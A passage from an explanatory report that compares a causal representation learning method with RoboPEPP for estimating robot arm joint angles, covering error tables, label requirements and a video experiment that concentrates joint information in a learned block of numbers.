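| RoboPEPP, about 1,300 labelled poses | 11° | 29° |
| RoboPEPP, about 6,500 labelled poses | 7° | 22° |
| RoboPEPP, all labels | 2° | 6° |

The typical errors here are square roots of the reported average squared errors. The CRL method was more accurate on every joint than RoboPEPP given 1,300 labelled poses, but somewhat less accurate on average than RoboPEPP given 6,500. It also needed a separate set of 1,000 labelled poses to convert its learned numbers into angles, so it reduces the labelling required but does not eliminate it. A user who can label the whole dataset would get much more accurate angles from RoboPEPP.

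The second experiment used videos of the moving arm, which violated even the weaker theorem's assumptions because successive frames were similar and moving one joint also moved others. The researchers trained a network to describe each image with 32 numbers and added a training goal meant to concentrate information about the joints in a chosen block of those numbers. This raised the share of the variation in joint angles that the block explained from 23% to 61%. All 32 numbers together explained 67%, down from 77% without the added goal, so some information about the joints was lost.

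This shows that the method can still be useful when its assumptions are only roughly true. But the block doesn't separate the joints from one another, so a user would still need labels to extract one joint's angle. Both experiments also used computer-generated images with fixed lighting and background, and the contrastive method had done well on simulated images of the light tunnel before failing on real ones.
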